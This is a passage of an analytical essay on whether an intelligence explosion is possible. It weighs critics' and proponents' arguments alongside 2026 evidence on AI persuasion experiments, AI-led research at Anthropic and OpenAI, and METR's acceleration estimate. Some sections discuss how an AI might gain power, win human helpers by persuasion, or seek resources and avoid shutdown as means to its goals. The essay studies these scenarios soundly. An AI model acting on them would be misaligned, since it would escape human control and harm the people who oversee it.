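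A figure of 98% looks too high, because AI researchers often wait for large programs to finish. Yudkowsky himself guessed that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up AI research by at most a factor of 5, which implies that computing could take up as much as 80% of research time.

However, the formula assumes that the mixture of work stays the same. Yudkowsky expected researchers who thought so fast to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. Suppose a project takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster reduces the total from 100 days to just over 20. But the researchers might run smaller experiments that take two days, and make up for the poorer data with ten times as much thought. Their 800 days of thinking would take 0.8 of a day, so the project would take 2.8 days, making it about 36 times faster than the original.

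How far researchers can rely on smaller or faster experiments depends on the subject. A programmer can often test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. A physicist can't use a small collider if only a large one reaches the necessary energy, and a biologist who wants to know whether a treatment extends human life has to wait for people to age. Because Yudkowsky excluded new physics and biology from his example, his factor of 50 doesn't contradict Kelly's point about cells and colliders. But it is a reason not to apply Kelly's criticism of thinkism equally to every field.

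### Mathematics and an enzyme

Mathematics is the most favourable case for a fast mind, because a proof needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No human team could write so many papers so quickly, though the number alone is weak evidence of how important the results are.

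Even here, the need for people to check results can cause delay, however fast the machine thinks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so mathematicians will need to read them. If each manuscript took an expert a month, the collection would take 60 years of expert work. Formal proofs remove most of this delay, although someone still has to check that the computer verified the right statement.

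Biology is closer to Kelly's picture. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic credited its model Claude with a part in discovering the system. But in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, published by The New York Times the same month, a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

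If the group is right, Claude's contribution depended on years of earlier work by people. It may still have been valuable, since researchers often have more data than they have had time to understand. Suppose, for illustration, that the analysis would have added a fifth year to four years of work if people had done it, and that Claude did it in a day. The analysis would have been 365 times faster, but the whole project would have been only about 1.25 times faster.

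## Does intelligence have a ceiling, and how much power does it give?

Slow experiments limit how fast a superhuman mind could make discoveries. Some critics also doubted that any mind could be far more intelligent than humans, and that it would gain much power if it were. These doubts are independent, because a mind could be far more intelligent than any person and achieve little, or only slightly more intelligent and achieve a great deal.

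### A limit on intelligence

Kelly argued that intelligence must be finite, in response to the belief that it "has an infinite scale". But an intelligence explosion requires only some room above the human level, and a finite scale may have plenty. For example, speed is finite, but light travels more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest human sprinter.

Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* uses the name "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that something with limits can't be dangerous. A supernova has finite energy, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepted that even the smartest mind cannot expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms, but limits that distant give people no protection.

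Kelly suggests that humans may already be at the maximum level of intelligence. This conflicts with a remark in Bostrom's book that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they were the first to do so. Bostrom's remark is a plausible guess that is not based on measurement.

Walsh listed some physical limits, such as the impossibility of knowing when a radioactive atom will decay, but he thought they probably left an electronic machine much more room than a brain has. He also suggested that complex systems may have limits that emerge from their complexity. His example was Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in human groups, which is based on a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Intelligence might have a similar limit. However, Dunbar's number depends on brain size,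 so it gives no reason to expect the same limit in a machine.

People have already reached the ceiling on some tasks. A careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses, and no mind can predict the flips of a fair coin more than half the time on average. Chess has a much higher ceiling. Masters had studied the game for centuries when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and today a program on an ordinary phone would beat the world champion. AlphaGo Zero also surpassed the best human players at Go. The best human performance can therefore be well below what is possible, even after centuries of effort, though two board games are too few to show how often this happens.

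*AGI Safety Literature Review* answers Walsh's point about limits by noting that a machine would still have an advantage in speed even if the quality of thought had a ceiling.

### Problems that are hard in the worst case

Walsh argued that even exponential improvements in computers are "no match for computational complexity". A delivery driver can visit 20 addresses in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ different orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years to try them all. Five more addresses multiply the number of orders by more than six million, so a computer six million times faster could handle only 25 addresses in about the same time. Other problems, such as working out whether any given program will ever stop, are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case however long it runs.

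Walsh acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case. A problem can count as hard because every known method takes far too long on some examples, even rare ones. Delivery companies use software that avoids checking every possible order of stops. For example, it can discard any route that crosses itself on a flat map, because uncrossing the route always makes it shorter. In 2006, a team of mathematicians found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip. Programmers likewise often prove that a particular program will stop, although no method works for all programs.

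Walsh had already pointed out, correctly, that shortcuts have limits too, and that even a superhuman machine could not find even approximately good solutions to some classes of problem. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest route that visits every place and returns to the start. If the costs of travelling between places can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a route within a fixed multiple of the cheapest, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. But if the costs are ordinary distances, a fast method from 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.

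*The Singularity May Be Near* answers that a machine need not solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. It also claims that new kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, avoid most of the limits. That claim is too optimistic, because quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems, and nobody knows how to make them solve the hardest routing problems quickly.

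Because of complexity, a huge advantage in computing power may bring only a small advantage in results when a problem has no shortcuts. Complexity limits people as well as machines, so it cannot show that human intelligence is near the ceiling.

### Intelligence as a trade-off

Cegłowski suggested in his Idle Words talk that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off. A smarter mind, he imagined, might despair, spend its time in "Buddha-like contemplation", or blog obsessively about the risk of hyperintelligence. Chollet made a similar point more seriously in passages that MIRI quotes. He wrote that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them, and that people with very high IQs are more likely to suffer from certain mental illnesses.

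Yudkowsky asked why the coordination problem does not prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He expected unusually clever chimpanzees to have more neurological disorders too, because biological systems often break down outside the conditions they evolved for. He also took the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years as evidence that extra brain size was bringing increasing returns.

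This evidence is about how much intelligence helps with survival and reproduction, which may differ from how much it helps with science. A defender of the trade-off could point out that human brains have stopped growing, but machines don't face the bodily limits on brain size, such as the width of the birth canal. Cegłowski's despairing machine is harder to rule out, though its developers would presumably notice that it did no work and train a different one.

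### Why the cleverest people don't rule the world

As evidence that intelligence is not power, Chollet noted that people with very high IQs don't "take over the world". He wrote that they would do this, and solve problems previously thought unsolvable, if the brain were the defining factor in solving problems.

Scott Aaronson's reply, which MIRI quotes, was "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" The mathematician John von Neumann helped found game theory and modern computing, worked on the atomic bomb and later joined the US Atomic Energy Commission. All three men solved problems that no one else had been able to solve, so they are good counterexamples to that half of Chollet's claim. But none of them took over the world, and von Neumann's influence on policy depended on a government that wanted his advice.

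Yudkowsky gave more weight to how little humans differ from one another. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. He also probably had no complex mental ability that other people lack, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. If an ability requires ten genes and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand inherits all ten. The ability is then too rare for natural selection to favour the separate genes strongly, so complex abilities evolve only when nearly everyone has most of the required genes.

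A simple model shows why Chollet's observation is weak evidence. Suppose a person's power is the sum of intelligence and everything else, such as wealth, ambition and luck, and that everything else has three times the standard deviation of intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and power is only about 0.32. In a group of a million, the most intelligent person would be about 4.75 standard deviations above average in intelligence, but about 67,000 others would have more power than that person could expect to have. Yet in this model each extra unit of intelligence adds a unit of power, so a machine 30 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be expected to have more power than anyone alive. Nobody knows whether the relation continues that far, and comparing people with one another cannot settle it.

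### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

Yudkowsky compared species, arguing that the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets does not prove that humans can't walk on the Moon. This is a good answer to the claim that the cleverest members of one species set a limit for all minds. It also shows that a modest biological difference can lead to an enormous difference in power. By Yudkowsky's figure, humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, yet humans now decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests.

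Comparing humans with chimpanzees does not show how much of humanity's power comes from individual intelligence. A chimpanzee would probably outlive a modern office worker if each were alone in a forest. People have had much the same brains for perhaps 200,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for most of that time. They gained most of their power over the planet in the last 10,000 years, as populations grew and knowledge accumulated. The difference between human and chimpanzee brains made cumulative culture possible, but that culture took a very long time to produce technology such as rockets.

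A machine that learns from the human record does not have to wait as long. But people can design machines, test them and switch them off, and chimpanzees never had that control over humans. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is also a single case, so nobody can use it to calculate how much power a given increase in intelligence would bring.

### Pinker on motives and knowledge

Pinker rejected the idea that we can infer how machines would treat humans from how humans treat animals. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now*, he compared this to worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles in flight, will swoop down and seize cattle.

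Pinker's first objection, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), was that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributed the human desire to dominate rivals to natural selection, and saw no reason why a designed machine should share it. He suggested that such a machine might be more like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

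Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, a view he calls the orthogonality thesis. Cegłowski disputed it. He thought that complex minds would have complex motives, and might not want to improve themselves or conquer anything. His example was a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. But Bostrom argues that even a machine with no lust for power might seek it as a means to another goal, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and impossible to pursue after someone has switched the machine off.

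Pinker discussed one version of this worry, in which a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He found such stories self-refuting, because a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would also understand what its instructions meant. This is hard to reconcile with his first objection, that being smart is different from wanting something. If that is so, a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. His appeal to ordinary engineering is more persuasive. In 2015 he expected progress to be slow enough for engineers to build in safeguards and correct the machines at every stage. That argument depends on the pace of progress and on how well people test what they build.

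Pinker's second objection was that a real mind has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by forming explanations and testing them. He contrasted this with the demon imagined by the mathematician Laplace, which knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. Even reading the whole internet, he argued, would not make a machine omniscient. This objection resembles Kelly's attack on thinkism. It is a good argument against omniscience but a weaker one against superhuman ability, since people have to learn in the same way.

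Pinker also quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined an AI that instantly designs a faster microprocessor and then has to get it made. Chip factories need enormous amounts of energy, specialised equipment and materials from around the world. Pinker concluded that even a power-hungry machine would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation.

### Hawking's cat and the emus

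Cegłowski doubted that intelligence would be enough to win people's cooperation. In his Idle Words talk, he said that Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier even if he had spent his career studying what motivates cats. Cegłowski expected listeners to object that Hawking was disabled, and answered that a new AI would have no body. It would run on a server and have to talk people into doing what it wanted.

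Cegłowski then extended the argument to minds with bodies and to groups. Einstein, whom he described as muscular, would have had to use force against the cat, and might have lost. In Cegłowski's account of the Emu War of the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus, but the birds scattered and defeated them.

These examples show that a more intelligent side can fail at a particular task, but not that intelligence brings little power overall. Humans decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed, and owners take unwilling cats to the vet every day. Cegłowski could answer that owners do this with their hands, which a program on a server lacks. But a person, unlike a cat, can understand an argument, so a program could try persuasion instead. Cegłowski also warned that a mind far above ours might be unable to think like a human. That is less likely for a language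 model, which learns from human writing.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models persuade people. The researchers, several of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

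The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against the control group | AI's lead over them |
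|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI also won over more of the participants who began by opposing a proposal. After the conversation, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

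Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by one point, a change that could easily be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and started in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage looked more like speed than quality.

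*Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that AI would persuade well because it could choose among many candidate replies and never get tired. Hackenburg and colleagues found a different likely cause, the number of checkable factual claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed opinions more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This part of the evidence is correlational, so it cannot establish that the claims themselves changed people's minds.

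The fourth experiment measured action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants from the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so friends, or salespeople who meet customers in person, might do better against an AI.

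These results count against Cegłowski's argument, because a machine that could only write text persuaded people to give away money, and did so better than professionals. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than handing over a factory, and an average shift of 13 points leaves many people unconvinced. Hawking had to persuade one particular cat, whereas an AI could approach many people. If one in every thousand were willing to help, it would have ten helpers after approaching 10,000 people, though the other 9,990 could report it.

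The AI in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told it to, so the results measure its ability to persuade, not any desire for power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this ability could strengthen wealthy companies, campaigns and states, or the developers who decide which positions their models argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with richer ones.

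## Does general ability include the ability to design better minds?

By definition, Good's ultraintelligent machine can design better machines. A real machine might outdo people at physics and persuasion and still be poor at designing AI. Bostrom's looser definition of superintelligence could still include such a machine, but an intelligence explosion requires skill at AI design.

General ability, skill at AI research, access to one's own workings, and the ability to improve them are easy to confuse, but having one does not guarantee having the others. Most clever people know nothing about AI research. A computer virus can rewrite its own code without being intelligent. Anyone who downloads an openly available language model can alter any of the billions of numbers inside it, but a random change is very unlikely to improve it.

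### The brain surgery argument

Cegłowski said in his Idle Words talk that a sudden takeoff requires some feature of an AI that it can optimise repeatedly to become better at self-improvement. He caricatured the idea with a robot that spends a weekend recompiling itself to be slightly funnier and slightly smarter, until its first joke on Monday kills its designers. He said he could not point to the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and become the greatest neurosurgeon in history by repeating the procedure, because brains are too interconnected. He thought the evidence so far suggested that artificial minds would be too. Real neural networks, he said, offer "no place to recursively tweak" them, short of retraining on even more data.

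He was right about the finished network. A language model's abilities lie in its parameters, and researchers understand only a little of what those numbers do. But nobody sets them by hand. In the simplest method, a training program starts with random values and repeatedly applies the rule

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters after $t$ steps, and $L$ measures how badly the model does on its training data. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how much a small change in each parameter would change $L$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An engineer can change the data, the measure of error, the step size or the structure of the network without knowing what any parameter does, and these choices are all written in ordinary code that people can read.

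That code can be tweaked, so Cegłowski's exception for retraining covers most of what developers do to improve their models. A machine could do the same work on its successor without operating on itself. Good's argument requires only this, since each machine has only to design the next one. A machine studying its own parameters would also have an advantage over the neurosurgeon, because it could experiment on a copy and discard the failures.

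Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a program that starts an intelligence explosion by designing better AIs. In his later MIRI reply to Chollet, he preferred the broader question of how a system's power grows with extra resources and further optimisation, and he pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had improved extremely fast without redesigning itself. The brain surgery argument does count against the idea that the robot could rapidly improve itself over a weekend, though. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, so a machine that improves its successor by retraining cannot go through many generations in that time.

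### Chollet's lone designer

Chollet asked whether future superhuman AIs could develop AI greater than themselves and answered, in a passage that MIRI quotes, "No, no more than any of us can." He thought that designing a mind takes a whole civilisation, so neither a single human nor a somewhat smarter machine could do it alone.

Yudkowsky replied that this limit applies to human brains, which evolution never adapted to building AI. A machine might have a larger and faster brain, specialise in programming, and connect directly to its own computing tools. He also rejected the general principle behind the argument, that if civilisation puts great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. He argued that Deep Blue had already disproved this for chess, so Chollet needed a special reason why AI design should be different. However, a team of people built Deep Blue, and AI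 design may be different because a chess player can see everything relevant to the next move, whereas an AI designer has to run expensive experiments to find out what works.

A simpler objection is that improving something is much easier than inventing it. One engineer can improve an existing engine, though nobody could build a car alone from iron ore. A machine working on AI would start with published research, software libraries and perhaps its own training code.

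The comparison with a lone human also fails once developers run many copies of a machine. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. These agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so 30,000 agents are worth less than 30,000 researchers with different ideas.

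Chollet could describe this as the work of civilisation, with machines as its newest tools. He expected future AIs to contribute to civilisation, which would use them to keep extending what AI can do. The disagreement is then about how much of the work people will continue to do.

### Walsh's distinction

Walsh thought one of the strongest arguments against the singularity was that its proponents confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. He was responding to Chalmers, who wrote that if people produce a human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and get something beyond any human. Walsh asked why that should be likely, since learning algorithms had not improved especially quickly or easily, and they often reached a level on a task that no amount of tuning would raise. Deep learning had made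 computers much better at recognising speech, but people had made all of those improvements, and a better speech recogniser is no better at designing learning algorithms.

Walsh noticed the same thing in humans, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning itself. Performance on IQ tests rose over the last century (the Flynn effect), but only slowly, and he thought improving one's own IQ was still about as slow and painful as a hundred years earlier.

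He also objected to treating human intelligence as the tipping point. Believers say that people are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh replied that this assumes its conclusion. People may not be intelligent enough to design the machine that would start the process, and even a superhuman machine may not be intelligent enough to continue it. Suppose, on an invented scale, that people at level 100 can build machines up to level 110, and that a designer at level 110 can do no better. Progress then stops at a superhuman machine. In the notation used earlier, $D(x)$, the best machine that a designer of intelligence $x$ can make, is 110 at both $x = 100$ and $x = 110$.

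No logical argument rules out the possibility that general ability includes the ability to design better minds. The speech recogniser is a poor example to judge this by, because recognising speech has nothing to do with AI design. A language model can write programs, and a learning algorithm is a program, so the model's skills now overlap with those needed to improve it. How much they overlap depends on what AI research involves besides programming.

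### Writing code and running experiments

Anthropic gives every new model the same test: make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude can rewrite, run and time the code repeatedly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

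This is very close to the kind of tweaking that Cegłowski thought impossible. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative. People also chose the goal and the measure of success in advance, which removes much of the difficulty of research.

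Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In one of its examples, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little more than some text, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

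These are all Anthropic's own figures. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is also wary of such estimates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It adds that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

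The improvement in coding supports a narrower claim than Good's. Developers train language models heavily on programming, so a model may be good at AI engineering because of that training rather than general intelligence. That skill would still be enough for Chalmers's version of the argument, which needs only one capacity that helps produce more of itself, such as programming ability.

### Choosing what to study

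*When AI builds itself* also describes an open-ended project from April 2026, in which Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to investigate whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

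The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, so they did much more than write the code they were asked for. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and a clear score makes research much more like Go. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. Its staff collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the human's or the model's next step was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Each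 figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points because the sample is so small.

The sample also favours the model, because it consists of human mistakes. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong in a fraction $w$ of their decisions, and both samples are typical, Claude makes the better suggestion in

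$$0.64\,w+0.20\,(1-w)$$

of cases. That exceeds one half only if $w$ is above about 0.68. Claude would therefore be the better judge overall only if researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time.

OpenAI's figures also show a gap between carrying out research and directing it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

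OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the stages of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew substantially, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output. OpenAI's measure, tokens, probably understates the importance of planning, since a researcher can cancel a six-month project in one sentence. Still, the small fraction is consistent with the company's statement that people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system or release it.

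Critics can fairly say that the work still left to humans matters most. Anthropic answers that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

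That answer is persuasive for routine progress, but delegation also creates new work for people. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and its staff now have many more ideas and tools than they can pursue. The company also suggests that models may acquire research judgement in time, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The comparison is imperfect because a person can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove good or bad, so developers get far fewer examples to train on.

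### How much of the work, and how much faster

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and oversees the work, but the AI does most of it. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work reached AL5, where a system would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human help.

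Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. A lenient judge could inflate the figures for both months. Leniency alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from less than 1% to 26%, but it could have contributed to such a rise if agents also began to leave fuller records of their work.

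The share of work that a machine leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast ($1/0.74$). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise it and wait for experiments.

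METR has since tried to measure the progress itself. At Anthropic's invitation, METR researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason, and its best guess was that AI accounted for much of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

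This is better evidence for premise 3 than a count of code or agents, because it concerns how quickly better models appear. It also comes from outside the company, although Anthropic supplied the data and AI developers give METR free access to their models. METR listed several ways its finding could be wrong. The acceleration might apply only to tasks a computer can grade, not to the messier ones that make up much of research, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

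ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He says Anthropic removed a good deal from the published report because the details of what is speeding up its AI development are commercially sensitive, and because he thought they might show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check.

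## Does self-improvement speed up or slow down?

Even with machines doing nearly all AI research, there would be no intelligence explosion if each improvement made the next much harder to find. Premise 4 is that improvements don't become that much harder to find. Chollet, Kelly and Walsh all rejected this premise, mostly by appealing to experience. Economists have since restated the question in terms of a few quantities that researchers can try to measure.

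### Chollet's case for linear progress

Chollet accepted that an intelligent system might help to improve itself, but he thought such feedback loops were common and did not explode. In passages that MIRI quotes, he noted that better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has greater military means to expand, and people with more money can make more of it. But he argued that each loop belongs to a larger system. When one part improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and the improvement provokes a reaction, as when an empire's neighbours unite against it. Chollet concluded that self-improving systems tend to make linear or S-shaped progress.

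His main evidence came from science. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, and that mathematics was not moving significantly faster than in 1920. One reason, he argued, is that researchers need longer training and end up in narrower fields as knowledge grows. Walsh made a similar point by citing the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that understanding natural systems more deeply requires ever more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Walsh added that even exponentially improving machines might make little progress if the problems they had to solve got harder more quickly.

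Chollet also claimed that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. He argued that the economy has kept growing exponentially, instead of running out of wheat in 1200, because people often find ways around bottlenecks. Chollet's own example of investing also counts against his claim, because compound interest is the textbook case of exponential growth. Exponential growth can be slow, though. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

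Over a longer period, economic growth even accelerated. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rates of population and output rose substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and allowed the population to grow further. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. This history supports both Yudkowsky's claim that a feedback loop can speed up for a very long time and Chollet's claim that something eventually interrupts it.

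Yudkowsky also objected that Chollet's examples are weak evidence about speed. A nuclear bomb also contains a feedback loop, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split about two more. Each round takes roughly ten billionths of a second, so 80 doublings take less than a millionth of a second. But a loop also needs a high enough return to keep growing. If each splitting atom split only 0.9 others on average, 1,000 of them would lead to just 9,000 more before the reaction died out, however fast the neutrons moved.

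Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies and the need to educate every new person from scratch, and he didn't expect either to hold back a unified machine. Barak thought science was accelerating, and pointed out that computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. None of the three had a unit for measuring scientific progress, so they couldn't settle whether physics was speeding up.

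### The growth equation

A simple equation makes the disagreement clearer. Let $I$ be a system's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I^{k}.$$

The exponent $k$ measures how much present ability helps with further improvement. It is 1 if doubling $I$ doubles the rate of improvement, and 0 if doubling $I$ doesn't change the rate.

| $k$ | Type of growth | $I$ at $t=0.5$ | $I$ at $t=10$ |
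|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.50 | 11 |
| 0.5 | Between linear and exponential | 1.56 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | About 22,000 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.00 | Infinite by $t=1$ |

For $k=2$ the solution is $1/(1-t)$, which Walsh used to explain mathematical singularities. He pointed out that many believers in the technological singularity predict only exponential growth, which never reaches infinity in finite time.

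Most of the debate about premise 4 is over the value of $k$. If progress were strictly linear ($k=0$), a more capable system would be no better at making improvements than a less capable one, which is hard to believe of AI research. Premise 4 requires a $k$ of at least 1. If $k$ is between 0 and 1, ability can still rise a long way, but its percentage growth slows. With $k=0.5$, a system that has reached 36 times its starting ability is growing at only a sixth of its original percentage rate.

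Walsh's example of improvements that halve each time is more pessimistic than any of these cases because its total gain has a ceiling, whereas the equation gives unlimited growth for every $k$, even a negative one. Diminishing returns do not always imply a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep shrinking, but their sum eventually passes any number. Walsh would need evidence that returns diminish as fast as in his example, and he gave none.

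Early data do little to show whether growth is linear or exponential. In the table, the two differ by only 10% at $t=0.5$, which is less than the likely error in most measurements of ability.

### Linear in what?

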